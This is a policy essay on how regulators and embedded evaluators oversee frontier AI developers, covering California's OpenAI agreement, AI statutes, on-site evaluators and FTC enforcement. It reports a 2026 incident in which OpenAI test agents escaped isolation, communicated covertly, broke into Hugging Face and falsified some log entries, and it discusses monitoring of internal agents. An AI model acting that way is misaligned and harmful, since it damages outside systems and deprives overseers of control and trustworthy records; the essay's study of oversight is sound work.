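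The attorney general has no express general right to inspect models, logs or test results, or to interview the engineers who produced them. OpenAI has no deadline for answering questions, and it does not have to answer under oath, keep records or report incidents. No outside assessor checks anything. The only clause that resembles a demand letter covers information about the four corporate changes. California would have a right to 21 days' notice and all the material facts if OpenAI decided to move its headquarters to Texas, but it has no such right when OpenAI decides to release a model, however dangerous.

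The agreement also specifies no penalty. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, which would have to decide the remedy for a missed meeting or an uninformative report. California agreed not to object to the restructuring on condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, so a serious deception could reopen the deal. That threat was credible before the restructuring, but became much less so once investors had bought into the new company, which raised $122 billion in March 2026. For less serious violations, the attorney general can complain at the next meeting or sue.

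A lawyer for the state could read the terms more broadly. Executives must be available "more frequently as needed", and refusing to discuss a serious incident would arguably break the promise of timely information. Both attorneys general also kept their ordinary powers over charities. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a group of advocates who had opposed the original plan, argued that the attorneys general could intervene if the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The group thought that the states had lost some authority because the nonprofit no longer managed the business, but that they might supervise OpenAI more in practice because the agreements provide for regular meetings.

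### Two delays and a break-in

The committee has used its power. In May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring, that the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said that at other times its requests for more data had delayed a release, and that the company had not pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever management sends it. But the delays became public only through a private lawsuit, and Kolter didn't explain in his testimony which risks caused them.

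The July incident was a harder test. OpenAI was testing unreleased models in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. Agents running on those models escaped, coordinated, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a critique published that September, Not For Private Gain (2026) says about 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

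| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | A team at OpenAI notices that agents in separate tests are communicating, but doesn't understand the significance |
| June 27 | Staff link suspicious activity to the tests and advise that stopping them "was not required" |
| July 4–7 | Agents crash an internal server; OpenAI repairs it and resumes the tests |
| Mid-July | The agents break into Hugging Face, which discloses the attack on July 16 |
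| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

The power to halt releases was not much use here, because nobody was about to release these models. But the committee formally has wider authority. It oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment" and can require measures up to and including halting a release. It could presumably have ordered tighter controls on the tests if it had known about the warning signs. It is still unclear whether anyone told the committee about them. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

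The meetings probably wouldn't have warned California either. The first signs appeared roughly two months before the attack, so a quarterly meeting had about a two-in-three chance of falling between them. But executives can't report a danger their staff haven't recognized. A right to inspect logs might have helped, but only if the state had employed someone able to see what OpenAI's engineers had missed.

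After the incident, OpenAI took several steps that the agreements didn't require. It let two outside research groups investigate the agents' behavior, and in August it paused many training and testing jobs for Astra, its next major model, until they met stricter security requirements. These steps count in the company's favor, but OpenAI chose them and set their scope.

### How much an outsider could verify

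Not For Private Gain's September critique goes through twenty commitments and gives each a status. It is the work of critics, but they sorted the commitments carefully enough to show where public evidence exists:

| Status in September 2026 | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain or to be determined | 3 |

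The largest group is "presumed compliant", which mostly means that no outsider had seen a problem or had any way to look for one. It includes the meetings with the attorneys general. Nothing public shows how often these meetings happen or what the parties discuss.

One of the three potential violations concerns the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions. The critique argues that the July incident casts doubt on whether the company gives safety enough priority. That may be right, but the rule is about directors' reasons, which a bad outcome doesn't reveal. Directors who considered only the mission could still have misjudged the tests. Board minutes and the advice directors received would be better evidence, but the California agreement gives the state no express right to either.

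The critique is stronger on resources. The company must give the nonprofit the staff and services it reasonably needs, but the safety committee consists of part-time directors, and the nonprofit's announced hires work on grants and general operations. There is no public evidence that anyone oversees the company full-time. A committee without staff depends on management to tell it what is going wrong, much as PwC depended on management's assertions at Google and Facebook.

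OpenAI's one clear deadline required a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the restructuring. The September critique noted that OpenAI hadn't named one. OpenAI named the director on September 9, according to the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card*, which calls this the bare minimum and criticizes it as last-minute, although it came six weeks before the deadline. Nine of the eleven nonprofit directors still sit on both boards. Because the clause included a number and a date, anyone could check that OpenAI had complied.

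The agreement sets no due date for the annual report. OpenAI must publish one "at least annually", which could mean by the first anniversary, October 28, 2026, or at some point in each year. It does not appear to have published a first report by early December. The agreement also leaves the contents almost entirely to OpenAI, which must "demonstrate" progress toward its mission and could do that by describing its charitable grants. Not For Private Gain wants the report to explain when the safety committee has used its powers, what management told the committee about incidents, and how much money and staff the committee has. The attorneys general could have put a list like that and a due date in the agreement with very little burden on anyone.

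### California goes to court

In a letter published by the Economic Security Project, a coalition had already urged California Attorney General Rob Bonta to evaluate whether the OpenAI nonprofit's structure, and its adherence to the agreement, protected it from conflicts of interest. After the July incident, his office opened a formal investigation. It served an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

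California sued OpenAI on November 16. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General's Office calls the attack foreseeable and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. It alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

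OpenAI disputes this account, and no court has yet decided who is right. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, a spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

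If the allegation about the subpoenas is even roughly accurate, the agreement did little to help California get information. The state had been entitled to regular meetings and timely information for a year, yet it would still have had to use subpoenas, as it could have with a company that had promised it nothing. A coalition of 15 states led by the Iowa Attorney General's Office had no such agreement but also demanded answers about the incident. In October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and its rival Anthropic.

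The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, possibly because those laws provide remedies that the agreement lacks. The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If the case settles, California may get the inspection rights it went without in 2025, but it would get them in the usual way, by suing a company after the harm.

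### A stronger condition of approval

A drafter with the same leverage could have added four paragraphs:

> (a) Within 14 days of a written request, the Company shall give the Attorney General sworn answers and any logs, test results or other records that bear on the safety committee's duties.
>
> (b) The Company shall notify the Attorney General within 72 hours of finding reason to suspect that a model, released or not, has reached a computer system it had no permission to use.
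>
> (c) At least 21 days before releasing a model that reaches the Company's highest risk threshold, the Company shall send the Attorney General the safety committee's decision and the evidence behind it.
>
> (d) The Company shall pay an agreed sum for each day that an answer or notice is late.

The reporting period in (b) begins when there is "reason to suspect" an incident, whereas under Facebook's order it begins only once an incident is confirmed. If the staff who looked into the suspicious activity on June 27 had found reason to suspect a breakout, California would have been notified by June 30, before the attack on Hugging Face. The paragraph also covers unreleased models, which a clause about releases would not.

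OpenAI would probably have fought hardest over (c). Three weeks is a long time in a market where Google released four models in seven weeks. Limiting (c) to models at the highest threshold exempts most releases, but it gives the company a reason to rate a borderline model just below that threshold. The attorney general could use (a) to ask how the company reached its rating.

Paragraph (d) is legally weak because courts often refuse to enforce contractual charges that punish a party instead of compensating for a loss. California would struggle to show that a late log cost it a particular amount. Courts might enforce a modest daily charge, but a penalty large enough to deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be more likely to be enforced if it were in a consent decree or a statute.

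Even a perfect agreement of this kind would cover only one company. California and Delaware had leverage because OpenAI had started as a charity and wanted to restructure. A developer that has always been an ordinary business has no such restructuring for them to approve. Government agencies could set similar conditions when they approve a merger, award a contract or, in the FDA's case, clear a medical device, but each set of conditions would reach only the companies that want that approval or contract.

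### What the statutes require

A statute can cover every developer above a certain size. Four laws deal directly with the most capable models: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act.

| Law | What developers must produce | Can the authorities ask at any time? | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Technical documentation; for the most powerful models, risk assessments and reports of serious incidents | Yes. The European Commission can demand documents and information to assess compliance | The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts |
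| California SB 53 | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | No standing right; the attorney general can issue subpoenas in an investigation | No required audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | A published safety framework, including how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks | The audit clause gives no such right | An independent audit every year, by a firm the developer retains |
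| New York RAISE Act | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | Depends largely on how a new office in the Department of Financial Services uses its powers | No required annual audit |

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but its original timetable delayed the Commission's powers to demand information and impose fines until August 2, 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that set its start date at January 1, 2027. SB 315 dates from 2026, and a developer planning its first audit would need to check the current text for its status and start date. All four laws are new and may have been amended since this was written.

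The Commission's power is the closest of these to the FTC's demand letters. A request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline, which provides some of the discipline that the FTC's letter about journalists lacked. If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can seek access to the model itself, including its source code. A developer that refuses a request or gives misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. As under the Twitter order, the refusal is itself a violation, and nobody has to prove that the model did harm.

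The European rules would still have applied poorly to the July incident. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer could therefore dispute a demand for an unreleased model's logs, even if a later version of that model were going on sale in Europe. The voluntary code for developers goes further in some respects. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code's signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models.

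SB 53 covers some risks from models that a company uses only internally, but it requires incident reports only in narrow circumstances. As signed, the law counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody might fall outside both definitions. Legislators presumably wanted to spare the state thousands of trivial reports, but a regulator can learn from a near miss before anyone is hurt.

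Developers also write the frameworks that SB 53 holds them to, and a company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code, while keeping its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found the new one weaker. The new framework lacks the older one's commitment to stop further development of a model that reaches certain critical capabilities. It applies largely to models released outside the company, while the older one also applies to models used internally. In the older framework OpenAI says it will work with outside evaluators, but in the new one it says only that it "may" seek their input.

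When a law penalizes broken promises, a careful lawyer will advise the company to promise less. Legislators could prevent this by setting minimum contents for a framework, such as coverage of internal models, or by requiring a company to explain every commitment it drops. The size of the penalty also matters. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so a $1 million penalty was roughly a millionth of its value, though a court could find many violations.

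Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's framework requirements. California has no such requirement. After the July incident, OpenAI wrote to California's governor calling for independent audits and shutdown controls under SB 53, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

The audit will have the usual weaknesses of a check that the company buys and schedules. An auditor who measures a developer against a framework that requires little may honestly report full compliance. The warning signs at OpenAI lasted about two months before the attack, so an auditor who visited briefly once a year would have had about a one-in-six chance of being there during them. An auditor who arrived later could still have found the June 27 decision in the records and asked who made it and why the committee did or didn't hear about it.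 This would have been useful, but too late to help Hugging Face.

A legislature could combine the better parts of these laws. Illinois's audit would give the regulator a yearly picture of the whole company. Between audits, the regulator would learn of changes from broader incident reports, which would cover near misses and unreleased models. A right like the Commission's would let it follow up without opening a formal investigation and defending a subpoena. California served a subpoena at the end of September and was in court less than seven weeks later, complaining about the answers.

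## Placing inspectors inside the company

California questioned OpenAI from outside the company and went to court when the answers didn't satisfy it. An inspector who works inside a company can examine its systems and talk to its engineers without waiting for its lawyers to reply. US regulators have stationed staff at nuclear plants and large banks for decades, and in 2026 AI developers began inviting outside evaluators into their offices.

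### Three engineers at Microsoft

The closest precedent in software comes from the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, which had illegally protected its monopoly in PC operating systems. In November 2002, a federal court entered a five-year decree that created a technical committee of three software experts. The government plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. The members were Harry Saal, Franklin Fite and Edward Stritter.

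Microsoft paid for the committee and gave it a permanent office on the company's campus. Members could interview any employee, inspect documents and equipment, and study Microsoft's source code under a confidentiality agreement. They could also hire engineers to help. The decree barred anyone who had worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the past year from serving. For two years after serving, members could not do other work for either. The committee reported to the plaintiffs every six months, or immediately if it suspected a violation.

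The committee came to spend much of its time on Microsoft's duty to license its communications protocols, the rules by which Windows PCs exchange data with Microsoft's servers. The licenses were meant to let rivals build servers that worked equally well with Windows, but they were of little use without accurate technical documents. The committee's engineers tested the documents by trying to write working software from them, and kept finding errors and gaps. Microsoft fell so far behind in fixing these that in 2006 it agreed to rewrite the documents and to extend the licensing duties by two years, to November 2009.

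In January 2008 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly extended most of the rest of the decree to the same date, at the request of a group of states and over Microsoft's objection. She reasoned that the decree's parts were supposed to work together but had not yet done so because the documents were years late. The rewriting was still unfinished in 2009, so the parties agreed to extend the documentation duties again, to May 2011.

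The committee found the problem because its engineers tried to use the documents. An assessor who only confirmed that the documents existed would have reported that Microsoft was complying. But the decree stopped the plaintiffs from using the committee's findings as evidence in court, and committee members could not testify. This may have made Microsoft's staff more willing to talk, though the government would have had to prove any violation again with other evidence.

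The committee also had more time than an AI inspector would have. New versions of Windows came out years apart, so the committee could spend years on one set of documents without the product changing.

### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at each US nuclear plant. Federal rules require the plant to give them office space and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors follow a standard program but can choose what to look at on a given day. They report to the NRC, which can fine the plant or order it to shut down. The agency has traditionally limited a posting at one plant to seven years to keep inspectors from becoming too comfortable with the people they watch.

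Inspectors stationed at a plant can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors were on site.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, according to Charnock and colleagues. The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own banks, and in 2014 it had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest of these companies. Examiners can investigate almost anything relevant to a bank's safety. Much of their influence comes from issuing confidential findings on what the bank must fix, with the threat of formal penalties if it doesn't.

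The law also bars certain senior examiners, for a year after they leave the government, from taking paid work from a bank they supervised. This removes the temptation of an immediate job offer, but an examiner willing to wait a year can still hope for a job there.

### What bank supervision achieves

The effect of supervision is hard to measure because, as with outside monitors, officials spend the most time on the companies that worry them. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses differences between Federal Reserve districts to address this problem. In each of the twelve districts, supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks. A bank that ranks near the top by size in one district might rank much lower in another, so two similar banks can receive quite different amounts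 of attention because of where they are.

The study compared matched groups of such banks. Those that received more attention held safer loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in downturns, but didn't grow more slowly or earn less. This is good evidence against the common objection that closer supervision must hold a company back, at least for the amounts of extra attention in the data. However, the study measured attention in hours, so we can't tell from it whether the examiners needed to be in the building.

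Cutting supervision seems to have led savings and loan associations to take more risks. In 1983 the office that supervised them in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff did not go. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) found that the associations it oversaw afterward took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed.

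Both studies depend on outcomes, such as bad loans and failures, that banks have recorded in much the same way for decades. A supervisor of AI developers would have no such record to learn from, and nobody could run a similar study until many developers had been supervised for years.

Even well-informed supervisors may fail to act. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. The Federal Reserve's review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had not pushed it hard enough to fix the ones they found. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Staff began preparing an enforcement agreement in August 2022 and had not completed it seven months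 later. According to the review, a shift in policy had led staff to gather more evidence before acting and to worry about burdening banks.

The officials in this case had legal access, a list of problems and the power to demand repairs, but no deadline for using that power.

### The case for supervising AI developers

Wills thinks AI developers need this kind of oversight because the technology changes too quickly for fixed rules and many of the most serious risks are still speculative. A legislature that wrote detailed rules now might burden companies for years without addressing the real danger. Supervisors could instead start by collecting information and spreading good safety practices among developers. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's license. They would also learn what a company's unreleased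 models can do and how its staff use them, which regulators usually can't see.

In his full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, supervision could work, and the goal matters enough to justify giving officials so much discretion. Kevin Werbach and Peter Conti-Brown (2026), whom Charnock and colleagues cite alongside Wills, also argue that oversight of frontier AI could draw on industries with on-site review.

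Wills considers several objections:

- **Scarce expertise.** AI companies pay far more than the government can. Wills answers that officials would get to serve the public and make important decisions, which some talented people value more than money. That may be enough to recruit a small team, but keeping one is harder, since a few years as a supervisor would make its members even more attractive to the companies. Schuett and colleagues reduce the need for expertise a little by giving regulators an easier task. They think officials are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed technical rules themselves.
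- **Capture by the industry.** Supervisors may come to see things as the company does, especially if they hope to work there. Wills relies on careful hiring and institutional design to prevent this. Rotation and limits on later jobs would help, at some cost in knowledge of each developer's systems.
- Expanding scope. An agency created to prevent catastrophes could drift into policing copyright or chatbots' political opinions. Wills would confine it to the most serious risks and to developers above his computing-power threshold. The X Corp. dispute suggests that the wording of the mandate matters more than the threshold, because the FTC's letter about journalists went to a company that the order plainly covered.
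- Leaks. Supervisors would hold information that rivals and foreign governments want. Wills says only that strong security is essential. On-site work helps here, because sensitive material need not leave the building.
- **Arbitrary discretion.** Wills concedes that broad discretion sits uneasily with the rule of law and leaves companies unsure how to comply. His main answer is to use supervision only where it is necessary. A right of appeal would be a more practical protection for a company that thinks an official has treated it unfairly.

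Judging by the case of Silicon Valley Bank, officials may be as likely to use too little discretion as too much. A statute could reduce that risk by requiring supervisors to publish, after a set time, how long each serious finding stayed open and what they did about it.

### The first evaluators inside AI companies

No US law gives officials this kind of standing presence at an AI developer, but a private version already exists. In March 2026, a member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring the AI agents its staff use. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer.

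The evaluator found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, which is good evidence that access from outside would not have been enough to find it. Anthropic fixed another within 24 hours of hearing about it. But one person could examine only part of the monitoring, and METR's public account describes no procedure for escalating a problem if Anthropic had declined to fix it. METR also removed some supporting context from its published report without marking every omission.

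The second assessment followed the July attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate. Those that joined the attack seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test they were taking would be scored.

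In about 7 percent of the agent records that the investigators evaluated, the agents had falsified entries, though always on a small scale. A regulator that demands an AI system's records from a company therefore needs a way to check them that the system can't influence.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the company's planned repairs were outside the scope. The three investigators received about 1,300 extremely long agent records, or about 72 per person per day if all three were on site for all six days. They therefore had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators could not run the model involved or look directly at data from the relevant infrastructure.

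They had planned to stay for two days. OpenAI invited them back twice, first to explain how it had compiled the data, then to provide a more complete set. The extra visits made the report much stronger but depended on OpenAI's willingness to arrange them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models and analyze their training data.

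OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also disclosed that the investigators knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. A bank examiner has less reason to worry about losing access, since the bank can't keep examiners out next time.

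### A proposal for permanent access

In September 2026 Charnock and colleagues set out how to turn such visits into a permanent arrangement. Evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. They would receive any further information they asked for unless the developer had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to explain to them. At a minimum, they would examine three areas:

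1. How the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, including what staff do when the monitoring raises an alarm.
2. Which systems those agents can reach, and whether they can get around their restrictions.
3. Whether models behave as intended throughout training and use, and whether current methods for ensuring this will still work on more capable models.

The proposal calls for continuous access, which would nearly remove the wait for a review from the delay formula, though evaluators would still have to recognize a fault. After a serious incident or a major change, people who already know the systems would investigate more closely. Until enough evaluators are available, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic visits with follow-ups after such events, but they don't consider this equivalent to continuous access.

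Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether any removal affected their conclusions. A senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and serious or unresolved problems would go to the board. The company would also publish which recommendations it accepted, how it would carry them out and why it rejected any others.

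Permanent access makes some problems worse. Employees may move awkward conversations to places the evaluators can't see, and evaluators who share an office with researchers for years may start to trust them too readily. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings. To protect confidential information, they propose company-managed laptops, limits on what leaves the building and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor.

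Government has a small part in the initial plan. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to eventually be able to take the most serious unresolved concerns to an official body, but acknowledge that developers may refuse to volunteer on those terms. Government's limited role is probably the plan's biggest weakness, because a company's board may have approved the decision that worries the evaluators.

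### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him comparing them to supervisors embedded in banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for the idea.

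| Start, in 2026 | Company | Evaluators | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic | One person from METR | Three weeks |
| July | OpenAI | Two from METR, one from Redwood Research | Six days over three visits |
| August | Anthropic | METR staff equal to about 2.5 full-time people | Eleven weeks |
| October | Anthropic | Six people from METR | Ongoing |
| November | OpenAI | Six people from Apollo Research | Four months |
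| November | OpenAI | A team from Transluce | Six weeks |

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto publication. This improves on the older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic block the review or cut any part of it, although the company did neither.

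In its first major report from this period, published on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was now doing some of the work. The team had held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Readers therefore have to take METR's word that the evidence supports its conclusion. METR's word is somewhat credible because it took no payment, but it falls short of the detailed public evidence that Charnock and colleagues wanted.

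Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. The investment could ease the shortage of qualified people, but Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should be independent of the company, so Anthropic should disclose how much other business the two firms do together.

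OpenAI took longer and promised its evaluators less. In September it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce is reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

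Several researchers told reporters that this was much less than Altman had pledged. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve the company before talking substantively with anyone else (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

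Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups and the questions they are studying but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet the pledge. That seems right, since someone who can speak only to approved colleagues and can't read the company's messages doesn't have employee-like access in any ordinary sense. But OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work, so outsiders can at least judge how much weight to give the results.

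### Why a contract is weaker than a legal right

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few people and close social ties to the industry, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. The first two complaints are matters of degree. Six evaluators are fewer than half the number that the Federal Reserve assigned to a very large bank, but one evaluator found real faults in three weeks. Government examiners also grow close to the people they supervise. The third complaint applies to any evaluator who works under a voluntary contract, however independent or well staffed.

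| | Basis for access | Who can end it | What happens after a refusal or a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's technical committee | Court decree | The court, or the end of the term | The government could ask the court to enforce the decree |
| Resident nuclear inspectors | Federal law and the plant's license | The NRC or Congress | The NRC can fine the plant or shut it down |
| Bank examiners | Federal law | The agency or Congress | The agency can require repairs, impose penalties or restrict the bank's business |
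| Embedded AI evaluators | An agreement with the developer | The developer, unless the agreement prevents it | Evaluators can complain, publish what the agreement allows, or leave |

On December 4, a committee of the British House of Commons failed to get METR's full November report. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, had asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company would not share the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's reason may well be sound. But the company itself weighed its secrecy against the public's need to know, whereas a bank can't withhold its loan records from examiners because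 a competitor would like to see them.

A contract also binds only the companies that sign it. The developers most willing to let evaluators in may be those with the least to hide, and they take on legal risk by doing so. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A regulator might obtain an evaluator's notes in the same way, but that risk could deter other developers from letting evaluators in.

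A settlement could combine the evaluators' skill with a regulator's authority. It would require the developer to host evaluators approved by the regulator and to get the regulator's consent before ending their access. The regulator would receive the full report under a duty of confidentiality, and the public would receive the redacted one. Refusing to give the evaluators a record would then violate the settlement order, as ignoring an FTC demand letter does.

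Employees might say less to evaluators who report to the government. The Microsoft decree suggests a compromise in which the regulator could use the evaluators' findings to decide what to ask for, but not as evidence in court. If the evaluators reported that a team had ignored an alarm, the regulator would send a demand letter for the alarm records and build its case from those.

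## Enforcing, changing and ending an order

Once a regulator has the records to prove a breach, it can sue for civil penalties, press for a stricter order, or let the matter drop. If a court entered the order, the regulator can also ask the judge to hold the company in contempt. An FTC order normally lasts twenty years, which is long enough for the officials who wrote it to leave, and their successors may not want to enforce it.

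### Penalties and contempt

Under the FTC Act, the maximum civil penalty for each violation of an order was $53,088 in 2025. If a company keeps failing to obey, each day counts as a separate violation. A judge sets the actual amount after considering factors such as the harm to the public and the company's good faith and ability to pay.

The maximum penalty per violation means little without a rule for counting violations. In 1981 an appeals court agreed that Reader's Digest had broken an FTC order with each of nearly 18 million mailings, but upheld a penalty of $1.75 million, or about ten cents a mailing. Facebook's 2019 penalty came to $5.56 for each of roughly 900 million alleged violations. At the maximum then in force, the total would have been $38 trillion.

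Suppose the developer under the self-harm settlement releases an update without running the required test and withdraws it after fourteen days, by which time a million people have used it. At the 2025 rate, the maximum penalty is $53,088 if the release counts as one violation, about $743,000 if each day counts, and about $53 billion if each user counts. The first figure wouldn't deter a large company, and no judge would impose the last. A settlement should therefore define what counts as one violation, for example each day that an untested version stays available, with a daily penalty that rises with the number of users.

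A company that disobeys a court order can be held in contempt. In civil contempt, the judge can impose a fine that grows until the company complies, or make it compensate the people it harmed. In 2015 the identity-protection company LifeLock agreed to pay $100 million to settle the FTC's charge that it was in contempt of a 2010 court order. Criminal contempt punishes willful disobedience and requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts generally won't hold a company in civil contempt if there was a fair ground of doubt about whether the order forbade what it did. An order that set a limit of 3 percent on an agreed test would leave much less doubt than an order to keep a chatbot "reasonably safe."

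In a joint comment published by Check My Ads (2026), fifteen advocacy groups say that any violation of the Twitter order can bring both penalties and contempt. The claim about contempt is doubtful, because under Judge Hixson's 2023 ruling contempt would cover very little. But the groups are right that the penalties matter. A company that deceives consumers for the first time usually faces no civil penalty, and without the order the FTC would have to build each new case against X from the beginning.

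A breach can also lead to more years of oversight. Twitter's 2011 order would have run until 2031. After the company misused phone numbers, it accepted a stricter order with obligations that last until 2042, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC).

Some breaches end with the company fixing the problem. Scott Zuckerman, whose company SpyFone sold apps for secretly monitoring other people's phones, accepted an FTC order in 2021 that also covered his other businesses. In March 2023, agency staff told him that he was violating it, partly because his assessor had relied on mere attestations. According to the FTC, he then improved his security program under its oversight and hired a new assessor, who found the program adequate by February 2024. The agency mentions no penalty. Handling the breach this way was probably a sensible use of the agency's time, but the repair took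 almost a year.

### The attempt to tighten Facebook's order

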